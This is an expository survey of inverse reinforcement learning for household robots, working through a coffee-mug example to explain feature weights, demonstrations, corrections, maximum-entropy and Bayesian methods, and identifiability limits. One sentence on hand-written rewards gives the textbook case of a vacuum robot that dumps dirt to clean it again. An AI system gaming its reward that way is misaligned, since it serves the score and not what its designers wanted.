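# Inferring human preferences by inverse reinforcement learning in interactive robots: what existing systems cover and what they leave out

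## What a robot needs to learn about a person's preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what a person wants from what that person does. From observed behaviour, such as a recording of someone guiding a robot arm across a table, IRL infers a reward function, which scores states or whole motions by how much the person wants them. A robot can use this function to plan motions that score well, including in situations the person never showed it. The method is called "inverse" because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies the reward function and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high score.

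As *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) recounts, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) introduced the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, with models of human and animal behaviour among the suggested applications. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell) derived three algorithms and named two uses: learning a skill by watching an expert, and finding out which reward a natural system pursues. A robot in someone's home needs both, since it has to find out what the person wants and then act on it. Inverse optimal control, from control theory, is closely related, and some researchers treat the two names as synonyms.

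### A mug of coffee, a laptop and a person

When a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table with an open laptop on it, a person sitting at the table may want the mug kept upright, low over the table, well away from the laptop and not too close to their chair. Several papers in the field use some version of this scene. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes an arm that brings a mug down from a cabinet while someone sits nearby. The arm may tilt the mug so far that coffee spills, which is a mistake for any owner, or carry it higher above the table than this owner likes, which is a mistake only for this owner. IRL has to infer both the general preference against spilling and this owner's preferred height.

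The state describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, in enough detail that the state and the later inputs together determine what happens next. For the arm, Losey and colleagues use the positions and velocities of the joints. An action is what the robot does at that moment, in their case the torques it commands at the joints. A person who pushes on the arm adds torques too, so the next state depends on both the robot's action and the person's push. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one execution of the task, here one carry from start to finish.

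A feature is a measurable aspect of a state or trajectory that a preference may refer to. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses four for a scene like this one: the horizontal distance from the robot's hand to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height of the hand above the table, and how closely the hand's vertical axis lines up with straight up, which measures how level the mug stays. The paper's table also holds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen. The robot can measure its distance to each, but the person does not care about them.

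The exact formula for a feature affects how the robot behaves. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) defines the laptop feature by horizontal distance so that the arm avoids passing over the laptop at any height. With straight-line distance, a mug held a metre above the keyboard would count as safely far away. The same paper's feature for personal space penalises closeness more when the arm moves in front of the person than at their side.

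A weight says how much, and in which direction, a feature counts. In the form that most of this literature starts from, the reward of a state s is a weighted sum of k features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ₁(s) is the value of the first feature in state s and w₁ is its weight. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its states. Because the weights are the same in every state, we can also calculate this reward by summing each feature over the trajectory, multiplying each sum by its weight, and adding the results. The apple has a weight of zero in this notation.

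The weights can change which path the robot should choose. In an invented example, an arm carrying a mug can go straight across or take a detour, and only two features count, the number of time steps the mug spends above the laptop and the length of the path in metres. One owner worries about the laptop and has weights of −1 per time step and −2 per metre. Another hardly worries about it and has weights of −0.1 per time step and −2 per metre.

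| Path | Steps above laptop | Length (m) | Reward for the worried owner | Reward for the relaxed owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 5 | 1.0 | −7.0 | −2.5 |
| Detour | 0 | 1.4 | −2.8 | −2.8 |

Both owners care about the same two things but weight them differently, so the worried owner's best path is the detour and the relaxed owner's is the straight line. Once the features are fixed, learning a person's preferences therefore means estimating the weights. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not change which path is best, and this is one of several ways different reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

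### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

The robot cannot observe the weights, so it has to estimate them from what the person does. Three kinds of evidence recur in this literature.

A demonstration is an example in which the person performs all or part of the task. The person might take hold of the arm and guide the mug around the laptop, or steer the arm with a joystick. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, consider demonstrations concrete, often intuitive to give, and well suited to complex tasks. They also point out that a set of demonstrations covers few situations and that the teacher must be able to perform the task. The second limitation matters for assistive robots, whose owners may need the robot because they cannot carry the mug themselves.

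A correction is an intervention that changes what the robot is doing, such as pushing its arm down when it is moving too high. When most of the motion is fine, a correction takes less effort than a full demonstration, but the person has to spot the error, and the correction doesn't show the rest of the motion they want. People also push imprecisely. Someone who wants the mug lower may tilt it or shift it towards the laptop while pushing it down, and Losey and colleagues warn that a robot that treats every part of the push as intentional will learn things the person never meant.

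A comparison is a person's statement that one trajectory is better than another. For example, the robot shows two ways of carrying the mug and the person picks one. The person doesn't have to move the arm, and can often choose between two motions without being able to say what the ideal one would be. But a choice doesn't show whether either option is good. Baraka and colleagues give the example of an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body, that offers its wearer two uncomfortable gaits. The wearer can hardly compare them, and an answer would not reveal that both are bad. They also list another signal, evaluation, in which the person marks the robot's behaviour as good or bad or gives it a score.

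An advantage of reasoning about a reward function is that all these signals provide evidence about it. Merker and colleagues note that the robot can update one estimate of the reward weights from demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or ordinary language, provided it has a model of how a person with given weights would produce each of them. That model has to allow for human error. The usual choice is the noisily rational (Boltzmann) model, which assumes that people choose better options exponentially more often but don't always choose the best one.

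### Why infer the reward at all

A designer could try to write the reward function by hand. Arora and Doshi give the example of a self-driving car merging onto a busy motorway. The designer might give the car +1 whenever an action reduces the difference in speed between it and the car in the adjacent lane, and −1 whenever an action increases it. This rewards the car for matching the traffic's speed, but not for keeping a safe distance behind that car or for leaving enough room ahead of the next one. The designer therefore has to add terms and tune them against each other by trial and error. When the tuning goes wrong, the reward can favour unwanted behaviour. In a textbook example, a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

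The difficulty usually lies in the trade-offs. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) uses the example of driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how a driver balances one aim against another. The same problem arises with the mug. Anyone can say that the arm should avoid the laptop and should not take too long, but most owners could not say how many extra seconds another ten centimetres of clearance is worth. They could steer the arm along a path they find acceptable, and that path would show something about how they weigh time against clearance. *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics* (Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) justifies learning from observation in this way, arguing that it is easier to show a desired behaviour than to specify it formally.

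Robots around people also need to learn preferences because no single set of weights is correct, so even a designer with perfect judgement could not write one down. Losey and colleagues observe that users differ in their objectives, and that one user's objectives can change between tasks and even between days. A manufacturer cannot settle before delivery how close the mug may pass to a particular person.

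When the reward is a weighted sum of features, IRL infers only the weights, and a person still has to decide which features the robot computes.

### Copying actions or inferring the reason for them

A robot can also learn from a person without any reward function. In behaviour cloning, engineers train a policy (a mapping from states to actions) to reproduce the action the person took in each demonstrated state. IRL and behaviour cloning are the two main branches of imitation learning. Vision-language-action models, the large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot motion, learn by behaviour cloning when engineers fine-tune them on demonstrations.

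*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares behavioral cloning with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing some of an expert's routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a certain junction, but may fail at a junction the expert never visited. An IRL method looks for what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can then plan a route through streets that aren't in the examples.

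Suppose every demonstration took the mug along the left side of the table because the laptop stood on the right, and then somebody moves the laptop to the left. A policy cloned from those demonstrations, which never showed another path, may still go left and carry the coffee over the keyboard. A reward function that weights distance from the laptop gives a different best path as soon as the laptop moves. Losey and colleagues expect the same benefit within a single task. After a person has pushed the arm closer to one table, they expect a robot that learned a reward to move closer to a second table as well.

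Cloning's second weakness is that errors build up during a run. A small error takes the arm slightly off the demonstrated path, into a state with few examples nearby, where the next error is likely to be larger. Engineers can reduce this drift by collecting more demonstrations in the states the robot actually reaches, but this means more work for the person teaching it. Differences in build also cause problems, since a motion that suits a human arm may not suit a robot with different joints and limits. A reward function can still apply to a different body, because it describes what the motion should achieve and lets the robot work out how to achieve it.

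IRL is not always the better choice. Behaviour cloning is simple and widely applicable, and with enough varied demonstrations it would also cope with the moved laptop. Most IRL methods need much more computation because they alternate between adjusting the reward and searching for behaviour that does well under it. A learned reward also carries over to new situations only as far as its features describe what the person cared about. If the robot in the example had no feature for the laptop and attributed the demonstrations to a preference for the left side of the table, it would fail in the same way as behaviour cloning.

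### What learning during use demands

A household robot has to keep learning while it works, from an owner who has other things to do, whereas in much of the work on demonstrations the person does all the teaching before the robot starts to learn. Woodworth (2020), in *Assistive Healthcare Robotics and Preference Learning*, derives requirements for such a robot from occupational therapy: users should not have to list all their activities and preferences, and the system should allow for preferences that change over time. Baraka and colleagues list a dozen desirable properties, including robustness to noisy teaching and low effort for the teacher. Seven properties bear most directly on how a robot infers a reward function during use, and each existing system has only some of them.

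- The robot should update its estimate after each interaction, which is called incremental learning. Under conventional control the arm yields to a push and then returns to its old path, so an owner who wants the mug lower would have to keep pressing on it.

- It should need little data, because every demonstration, push and answer costs the owner time and patience.

- It should handle preferences at two levels. A task-level preference concerns which steps to do, in what order and with which objects; a motion-level preference concerns how the robot carries out a step. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, give examples of both for putting a mug on a table: an owner who likes to protect the surface wants it on a coaster, while another wants the arm to keep clear of a certain area on the way. Owners have wishes of both kinds about the same chore, and Newman (2024) describes the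 possible preferences about a job like setting a table as almost endless.

- It should be able to acquire new features, since a weight can attach only to something the robot already measures. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a person teaches an arm the missing idea of horizontal distance from the laptop by starting above the laptop and moving the arm away until the distance feels comfortable.

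- It should work from sensor data, because a robot in a kitchen receives camera images and joint readings, and nobody hands it the distance to the laptop as a number.

- It should carry preferences across tasks, or the owner will have to teach the same thing again for every chore. Woodworth and colleagues imagine a robot that learns during therapy exercises that someone has difficulty bending down, and later, when helping to cook, fetches whatever is stored near the floor.

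- It should keep track of how sure it is about each weight, so that it can direct its questions where they are useful. The robot that Merker and colleagues describe has learned from demonstrations how the owner feels about the laptop but not how close to the owner the mug may pass, and it therefore offers two trajectories that differ in just that distance. When nobody is available to answer, a robot with such an estimate can still choose a path that avoids the doubtful region altogether.

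## Recovering a reward function from demonstrations

Inferring a reward from a demonstration starts with an assumption about the person, namely that they chose this trajectory over others because it scored better by their own standards. The algorithm then searches for weights under which that choice makes sense. The classic methods all use the linear reward introduced above, added up over a whole trajectory τ:

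R(τ) = w · Φ(τ)

Here Φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the trajectory, w is the list of weights, and the dot stands for the weighted sum.

This section uses an invented example in which a robot arm can carry a mug along three paths. The paths differ in length, measured in metres, and in a closeness score that rises with the time the mug spends near a laptop. The robot considers two hypotheses about its owner. A relaxed owner gives both length and closeness a weight of −1, while a cautious owner gives length a weight of −1 and closeness a weight of −4.

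| Path | Length | Closeness | Reward for the relaxed owner | Reward for the cautious owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.8 | −4.2 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| C | 1.6 | 0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |

The relaxed owner's best path is B and the cautious owner's is C. The owner now takes hold of the arm and guides it along C.

### Matching features and maximising a margin

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a robot can perform as well as the demonstrator without finding the true weights. Under a linear reward, two behaviors with the same average feature totals earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. A robot that matches the demonstrator's averages therefore does as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standards. If the robot's averages are only within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, and the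 absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, its expected reward falls short by at most ε.

Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its average feature totals. It then finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, plans the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It repeats these steps until no weights of limited size put the demonstrator ahead by more than ε. A designer can then pick an acceptable policy from the collection, or the robot can switch between several at random so that its average feature totals match the demonstrator's. The number of demonstrations needed to guarantee this result depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

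Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator with 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced every style, including one in which the driver hit as many cars as possible. The learned weight on collisions was +0.234 for that style and −0.077 for a polite one. These weights look sensible, but the theory guarantees only how well the learned policy performs, not that the weights will be sensible.

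Matching averages can also produce behaviour that the person would reject. If an owner always takes a fourth path with totals of 1.3 and 0.4, a robot that chooses between A and C by coin flip has the same averages but carries the coffee close past the laptop on half of its trips. A linear reward gives both behaviours the same score, although the owner might not consider them equally good.

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) looked for a single set of weights under which the demonstrated path scores higher than every alternative by a margin. The required margin grows with how much the alternative differs from the demonstration, measured, for example, by the number of places the alternative visits that the teacher did not. Because real demonstrations are imperfect, the method allows them to fall short of the margin but penalizes the shortfall.

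To update the weights, the algorithm adds the required margin to each alternative's reward and plans the best path under this inflated reward. This path is the demonstration's strongest rival. The algorithm then shifts the weights towards the demonstration's features and away from the rival's. In the mug example, suppose we start from the relaxed owner's weights and require a margin of 1 over both alternatives. The strongest rival to C is B, so the update direction is Φ(C) − Φ(B) = (0.4, −0.3), leaving aside a term that keeps the weights small. This update reduces the penalty on length and increases the penalty on closeness. Each round needs only one planning run per demonstration, so engineers can use whichever fast planner suits the problem. Ratliff and colleagues taught a route planner on one region of a map, once with a path that kept to the road and once with a path that looked for concealment.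 In a separate region, the planner showed the corresponding behaviour each time.

The method has trouble when no reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than everything else. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that this happens often, either because the person behaved imperfectly or because the robot's description of the scene leaves out something relevant. It happens even when an owner demonstrates path B on Monday and path C on Tuesday, since each path would have to be clearly better than the other.

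### Maximum entropy and the noisily rational model

Ziebart and colleagues dealt with inconsistent demonstrations by giving every path a probability. Many probability distributions have the same average features as the demonstrations, and some of them favour particular paths for no reason that the features supply. The maximum entropy principle selects the most evenly spread distribution that still matches the averages. When actions have predictable results, this distribution has the form

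P(τ | w) = exp(w · Φ(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · Φ(τ′)) over every path τ′ that the person could have taken. Dividing by Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Under the noisily rational model, applied to whole trajectories, paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. Many versions multiply the reward by a number, β, which describes how reliably the person picks the better option. With β at zero the person chooses at random, and with a very large β they nearly always choose the best path. Because β appears only multiplied by the reward weights, doubling the weights and halving β predicts the same behaviour, so choices alone cannot determine the two separately.

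With β = 1, the model predicts that the relaxed owner takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and the cautious owner with probabilities 0.05, 0.29 and 0.66. Path C has the same reward, −1.6, for both owners, so its probability differs only because Z(w) does. The cautious owner gives A and B much lower rewards, which makes Z(w) smaller and C more probable.

Learning means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. To improve the weights, the algorithm follows the gradient of the log-likelihood, which shows in which direction and how steeply to change each weight:

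gradient = (average Φ of the demonstrations) − (average Φ that the model expects)

With the relaxed owner's weights, the model's paths have an average length of 1.28 and an average closeness of 0.34. The demonstration has a length of 1.6 and a closeness of 0, so the gradient is (0.32, −0.34). Adding it to the weights once gives (−0.68, −1.34) and raises the probability of C from 0.34 to 0.42. This update compares the demonstration with an average over all paths, rather than with one rival as the maximum margin update did. When the gradient reaches zero, the model's average features equal the demonstrator's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee on performance applies again.

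With C as the only demonstration, the gradient never reaches zero, because larger weights always push the probability of C closer to 1. The weights need a penalty to keep them from growing without limit, and the training procedure that Ziebart and colleagues used has roughly that effect.

### The cost of the normalising sum

In the mug example, Z(w) has three terms. But a robot that can move in four directions on a grid has about a trillion possible sequences of 20 moves, and each further move multiplies that number by four. The algorithm must recompute both Z(w) and the average over all these paths each time the weights change.

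Ziebart and colleagues work through the states in two passes instead of listing the paths. The backward pass starts at the end of the task and computes, for each state, the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from it. Each sum is built from those of the neighbouring states, and together the sums give the probability of each action in each state. The forward pass starts from the initial state and uses those probabilities to calculate the expected number of times the person visits each state under the model. Multiplying each state's features by its expected visits and adding the results gives the average that the gradient needs.

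The amount of computation then depends on the number of states and actions instead of the number of paths. That is manageable for a road network but not for a robot arm, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state, as Arora and Doshi explain. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven velocities, and allowing ten values for each gives 10¹⁴ states. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, approximate the reward only near the demonstrated trajectory. A demonstration then just has to be better than small variations of itself, so their method can also learn from people who did not find the best route overall.

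When actions have uncertain results, a path depends partly on luck. The original method assumes that chance has little effect on how people behave. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, drops this assumption and makes each action's probability depend only on what has happened up to that moment. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it the most popular formulation of IRL.

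For the main experiment in their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of position data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and described each route by 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns. They fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their starting points and destinations. To save time, they summed over a smaller set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones.

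| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisily rational at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement over each of the other models was statistically significant but fairly small, since a model that picks the fastest route already achieves most of the accuracy. The test also measures how well the weights predict routes between known endpoints in the same city, and weights can do this well without being the drivers' actual weights.

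### Keeping a probability for every reward

The methods described so far return a single set of weights or a collection of policies. A robot that has seen one demonstration should still be unsure which reward function is correct, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) represents that uncertainty with probabilities. The method assigns each candidate reward function a probability before the robot sees any behaviour (the prior) and updates it with Bayes' theorem after each observation. The updated probability is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the observed behaviour under that reward function.

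In the mug example, an even prior gives each hypothesis about the owner a probability of 0.5. After one demonstration of C, the probability of the cautious hypothesis is

0.5 × 0.656 / (0.5 × 0.656 + 0.5 × 0.342) ≈ 0.66

A second demonstration of C raises it to about 0.79. The probability rises slowly because setting β to 1 assumes that people choose quite erratically. With β at 5, a single demonstration would raise the probability to 0.75, and if people never made mistakes, it would rule out the relaxed owner.

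The robot still has to choose a path while it is unsure. Ramachandran and Amir prove that it loses least on average if it plans for the mean of the candidate rewards. In the example, this makes the robot careful, because a cautious owner would mind a mistake much more, and that possibility strongly affects the mean. Before any demonstration, the mean weights are (−1, −2.5), for which C is the best path. Even if the owner always demonstrated B, the robot would need nine demonstrations before it chose B itself.

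Their model of the person differs slightly from that of Ziebart and colleagues because it applies noisy rationality to each action separately, rather than to whole paths. An action's probability grows exponentially with the total reward the person could still collect after taking it. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. In the model of whole paths, each route has a probability of one third. In the model of single actions, the person first chooses between two directions, so the separate route has a probability of a half and the other two a quarter each. These probabilities change on the way back, although the routes are the same. A robot that uses the wrong model could mistake the layout of the roads for a preference.

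A realistic problem has infinitely many candidate rewards, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples. Their algorithm makes a small change to the current reward and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the new reward's probability to the current one's, so it visits probable rewards more often. It saves computation by planning again only when the change in reward alters the best policy. They compared it with one of the algorithms from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator had stopped learning shortly before it reached the best policy, and the other planned slightly too few steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true reward and led to better policies. The model therefore tolerated these mild errors better than a method that makes no allowance for errors.

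The prior can also encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one shape of prior for problems in which most states hardly matter and another for problems with a few valuable goals. Ratliff and colleagues explain that maximum margin planning similarly lets a designer pull the weights towards an initial guess, or penalize one kind of terrain at least twice as heavily as another.

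### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

People other than the cautious owner might also demonstrate C. Someone with no preferences, whose weights are both zero, would take C one time in three, almost as often as the relaxed owner. Someone who enjoys long paths and doesn't care about the laptop, with weights of +1 and 0, would take it with probability 0.45. Further demonstrations of C make it less likely that the owner has no preferences, since someone without preferences would sooner or later take A. But they don't distinguish caution from a love of long paths, because the path that stays furthest from the laptop is also the longest. To distinguish the two, the robot has to watch the owner in a scene where a long path passes close to the laptop.

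The reward is even more ambiguous when it can take any value in any state. If we assume that the person always acts optimally, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Behaviour also cannot reveal the reward of a state that the person had no way to reach. A third source of ambiguity is shaping, which adds rewards that cancel out along the way. For example, the mug could earn a bonus of 5 on entering the middle of the table and lose 5 on leaving it. Every path that starts and ends outside the middle would have the same total as before, so the owner would make the same choices.

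Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards are compatible with a noisily rational person's behaviour. They assume that the observer knows how the environment works, how noisy the person is, and the exact probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. All the compatible rewards then have the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

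Here λ is the amount of noise (the inverse of β), and γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The function v can be anything, and each choice of v gives a different reward but exactly the same behaviour.

We can check this by counting. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour gives only three independent numbers per state, or 300 in total. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one value v(s) for each state s, where v(s) is the total reward the person expects from that state onwards. So watching someone go to a place does not show whether they like being there or like where it leads.

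This makes no difference while the setting stays the same, because the same actions are optimal under all the compatible rewards. But it matters when the robot uses the reward in a new setting, which was one of the main reasons for inferring a reward. The terms in v cancel only for the transitions under which the robot learned the reward, so if the same actions start to have different results, a wrong choice of v can lead to wrong behaviour.

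The ambiguity also makes it hard to measure how accurate a learned reward is. Arora and Doshi note that comparing its numbers with the true reward's is of little use, since very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Counting the states in which the learned and true policies differ can also mislead, because one wrong action may ruin the task. They describe a better measure, the inverse learning error, which is the difference in value between the two policies under the true reward. Researchers can calculate it in simulations but not for a real owner, whose true reward is unknown.

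### Observing the same person in different environments

Cao and colleagues also prove that observing behaviour under the same reward in a second environment can remove nearly all of this ambiguity. If actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments, the reward is determined up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice in their setting. For the mug, the second environment might be the same table with a barrier across one of the routes. Observing two people who share a reward but discount the future at different rates can serve the same purpose. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two environments to determine the reward up to a constant, which is intended to be easy to check in practice.

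One environment can be enough to recover the reward if the task has a fixed length and the reward doesn't change over time. Cao and colleagues show that the observer must also know the reward for the final state, and the person must be able to reach every state and vary how long they spend in each. The approaching end of the task serves the same purpose as a second environment, because someone with one step left has less future to consider than someone with twenty.

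All these results assume the observer knows the person's action probabilities exactly, which would take an unlimited number of observations. A household robot gets only a handful of demonstrations, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that errors in the estimated policy carry over into the estimated reward. Cao and colleagues add that the two environments should not be too similar, because small errors in the observations can then become large errors in the reward.

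A robot that learns only a few weights faces less ambiguity than the theorems suggest. Four weights cannot express an arbitrary function v, so most of the alternative rewards are ruled out. Ambiguity remains when features vary together, as length and distance from the laptop did above. Limiting the weights also helps only if the features are the right ones, and a later section covers missing features.

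### Preference or irrationality

So far the observer has known how the person turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the observer can still learn without that knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

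Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. Suppose an owner always carries the mug along C. They may want to protect the laptop and act sensibly, want to spill coffee on it and always do the opposite of what would serve that aim, or want nothing and follow C out of habit. All three would produce the same actions in every scene, so watching the person in more environments does not resolve this ambiguity as it did the earlier one. A robot that makes no assumption about the planner also has no safe way to act, because for any policy it follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

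Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations would not lead a robot to favour the sensible description over the second and third, even though those two seem absurdly contrived. They measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for the person's behaviour, a few extra lines are enough to express "this person wants nothing and does this anyway". Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so an owner who wants to ruin the laptop and always fails is about as simple to describe as one who wants to protect it.

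A realistic description is much more complex because it has to contain every bias to the right degree. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers shift the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. This last step is less secure than the others, though the point about reversed rewards does not depend on it. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, based on the complexity of known biases and the failure of earlier attempts to derive a person's preferences from behaviour by a simple rule.

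They conclude that the observer has to bring in what they call normative assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which rewards are likely. No amount of observation can supply these. People evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. The noisily rational model is itself a normative assumption that people tend to pursue what they want, which rules out the would-be saboteur from the start. Few would object to that for someone carrying coffee past their own laptop. The model also implies that people's mistakes are random, an empirical claim that is often false.

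### When mistakes are systematic

Random mistakes largely cancel out. If a relaxed owner really chose among the three paths with the probabilities that the model predicts, they would sometimes take A, and each A would count almost six to one against the cautious hypothesis. Over many demonstrations, the robot would settle on the right answer. Suppose instead that the relaxed owner finds the arm awkward to steer and always swings wide, demonstrating C although they would prefer B. After ten demonstrations, the robot gives the cautious hypothesis a probability above 0.998. More data has made the robot more certain of a wrong answer, and its estimate contains no sign of the error.

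Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Evans and colleagues showing that the noisily rational model can fail when people depart from rationality in systematic ways. When a person repeats a suboptimal action, the inference goes wrong. They also cite research by Milli and colleagues in which a wrong model of the person's reward led to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

*Data for IRL*, a forum post about learning human values, describes how an algorithm can misjudge what a person values. A risk-averse person may choose a safe option even though a gamble has the higher expected value by their own reward function. An algorithm that doesn't account for this aversion will overestimate how much they value the safe outcome. False beliefs have a similar effect. Someone who takes a longer route because they don't know about the shortcut appears to like something along the way. *Data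 for IRL* adds that if a recording is so short that it shows only the first part of a plan, many different goals would explain the person's behavior.

One response is to model the bias explicitly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with specific flaws in their planning, such as looking only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. If the robot in the mug example had a third hypothesis, that the owner is relaxed but swings wide, ten demonstrations of C would no longer make it certain that the owner is cautious. It still couldn't tell a cautious owner from a relaxed one who swings wide, because both hypotheses predict C. It would need a situation where their predictions differ, such as one where the owner can steer without effort. Varied situations become useful again, but only because the robot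 already has a specific model of what the bias is and when it operates.

This approach requires somebody to think of each bias in advance. A more flexible method learns the planner from data. One such attempt, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts from noisy rationality and then adapts the planner to fit someone who errs systematically. Starting close to noisy rationality is still an assumption, but a weaker one than requiring it throughout. The post's author expects more flexible models of human decisions to need more data, which an owner may not be willing to provide. A commenter on the post thinks explicit and learned models of bias both look very hard, and expects people's comparisons between options to be better evidence.

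People who know that the robot is learning may also depart from the model on purpose, for example by exaggerating the detour to make their preference clear. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues prove in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that acting as if the robot were not learning is not the best way to teach it.

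## Learning from physical corrections during the task

People usually finish a demonstration before the robot starts work, but they make corrections during the task, for example by pushing down an arm that is carrying a mug too high. The most common way for an arm to respond is impedance control, which makes it behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path, so it returns to that path when the person lets go. Losey and colleagues argue that this discards information. People often push on purpose because they think the robot is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence that the weights behind the planned path are wrong. In their method, the robot revises the weights after each push and replans during the task.

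### The weights as a hidden part of the state

Losey and colleagues treat the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of decisions in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the state. The hidden part is the weights w, and the robot's only observations of them are the person's pushes. The reward is the usual weighted sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the force the person applies, because people would rather not have to push.

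To learn from a push, the robot needs a model of how people with different reward weights would push. Losey and colleagues apply the noisily rational model to the total reward that would follow each possible push, assuming the robot behaves as the person wants from then on. Treating pushes as disturbances amounts to assuming that the weights don't affect how likely each push is, so no push can change the robot's estimate of them.

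An exact solution of the POMDP would give the best response to every push, including when to try a motion just to find out more about the person. But nobody could compute it in time. The hidden weights enlarge a state space that is already huge for an arm, and the robot has between a few milliseconds and a few seconds to react. Losey and colleagues therefore simplify the problem in three ways:

- The robot acts as though it will know the true weights at the next time step. It can then plan and learn separately, but it never experiments to see how the person reacts.

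- It keeps one best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every possible set.

- It compares whole trajectories instead of working out the value of every action in every state.

In a small simulation with only two possible weights, the simplified robot had a normalised regret (the reward lost compared with the best behaviour) of 0.62, against 0.55 for a robot that made only the first simplification. Plain impedance control did worse than both by a much larger margin. Both robots made the first simplification, so the test does not show what a robot loses by never experimenting.

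### How a push changes the weights

A push happens at one moment, while the reward scores a whole trajectory. The robot therefore converts the push into a corrected trajectory:

corrected = planned + μA⁻¹U

Here U contains the person's torques at the moment of the push and zeros at all other times, and μ sets the size of the change. The matrix A links each point of the path to the points before and after it. The point under the person's hand moves most and its neighbours follow, as when someone pulls sideways on an elastic band with fixed ends. Without these links, only that point would move, leaving a spike in the path.

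The robot treats the corrected trajectory as one that the person prefers to its plan. The noisily rational model again requires a sum over every trajectory the person could have chosen. Losey and colleagues approximate it near the planned trajectory, which leaves only the difference in reward between the corrected and planned trajectories. They also assume a bell-shaped prior around the robot's starting weights. The most probable weights after a push are then

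w ← w + α(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

The update raises the weight of each feature that the push increased and lowers the weight of each feature that it reduced. The learning rate α is the variance of the prior over the weights, so a larger variance produces larger changes. Apart from the margin, this is the update used in maximum margin planning, with the corrected trajectory in place of the demonstration and the robot's own plan in place of the highest-scoring alternative.

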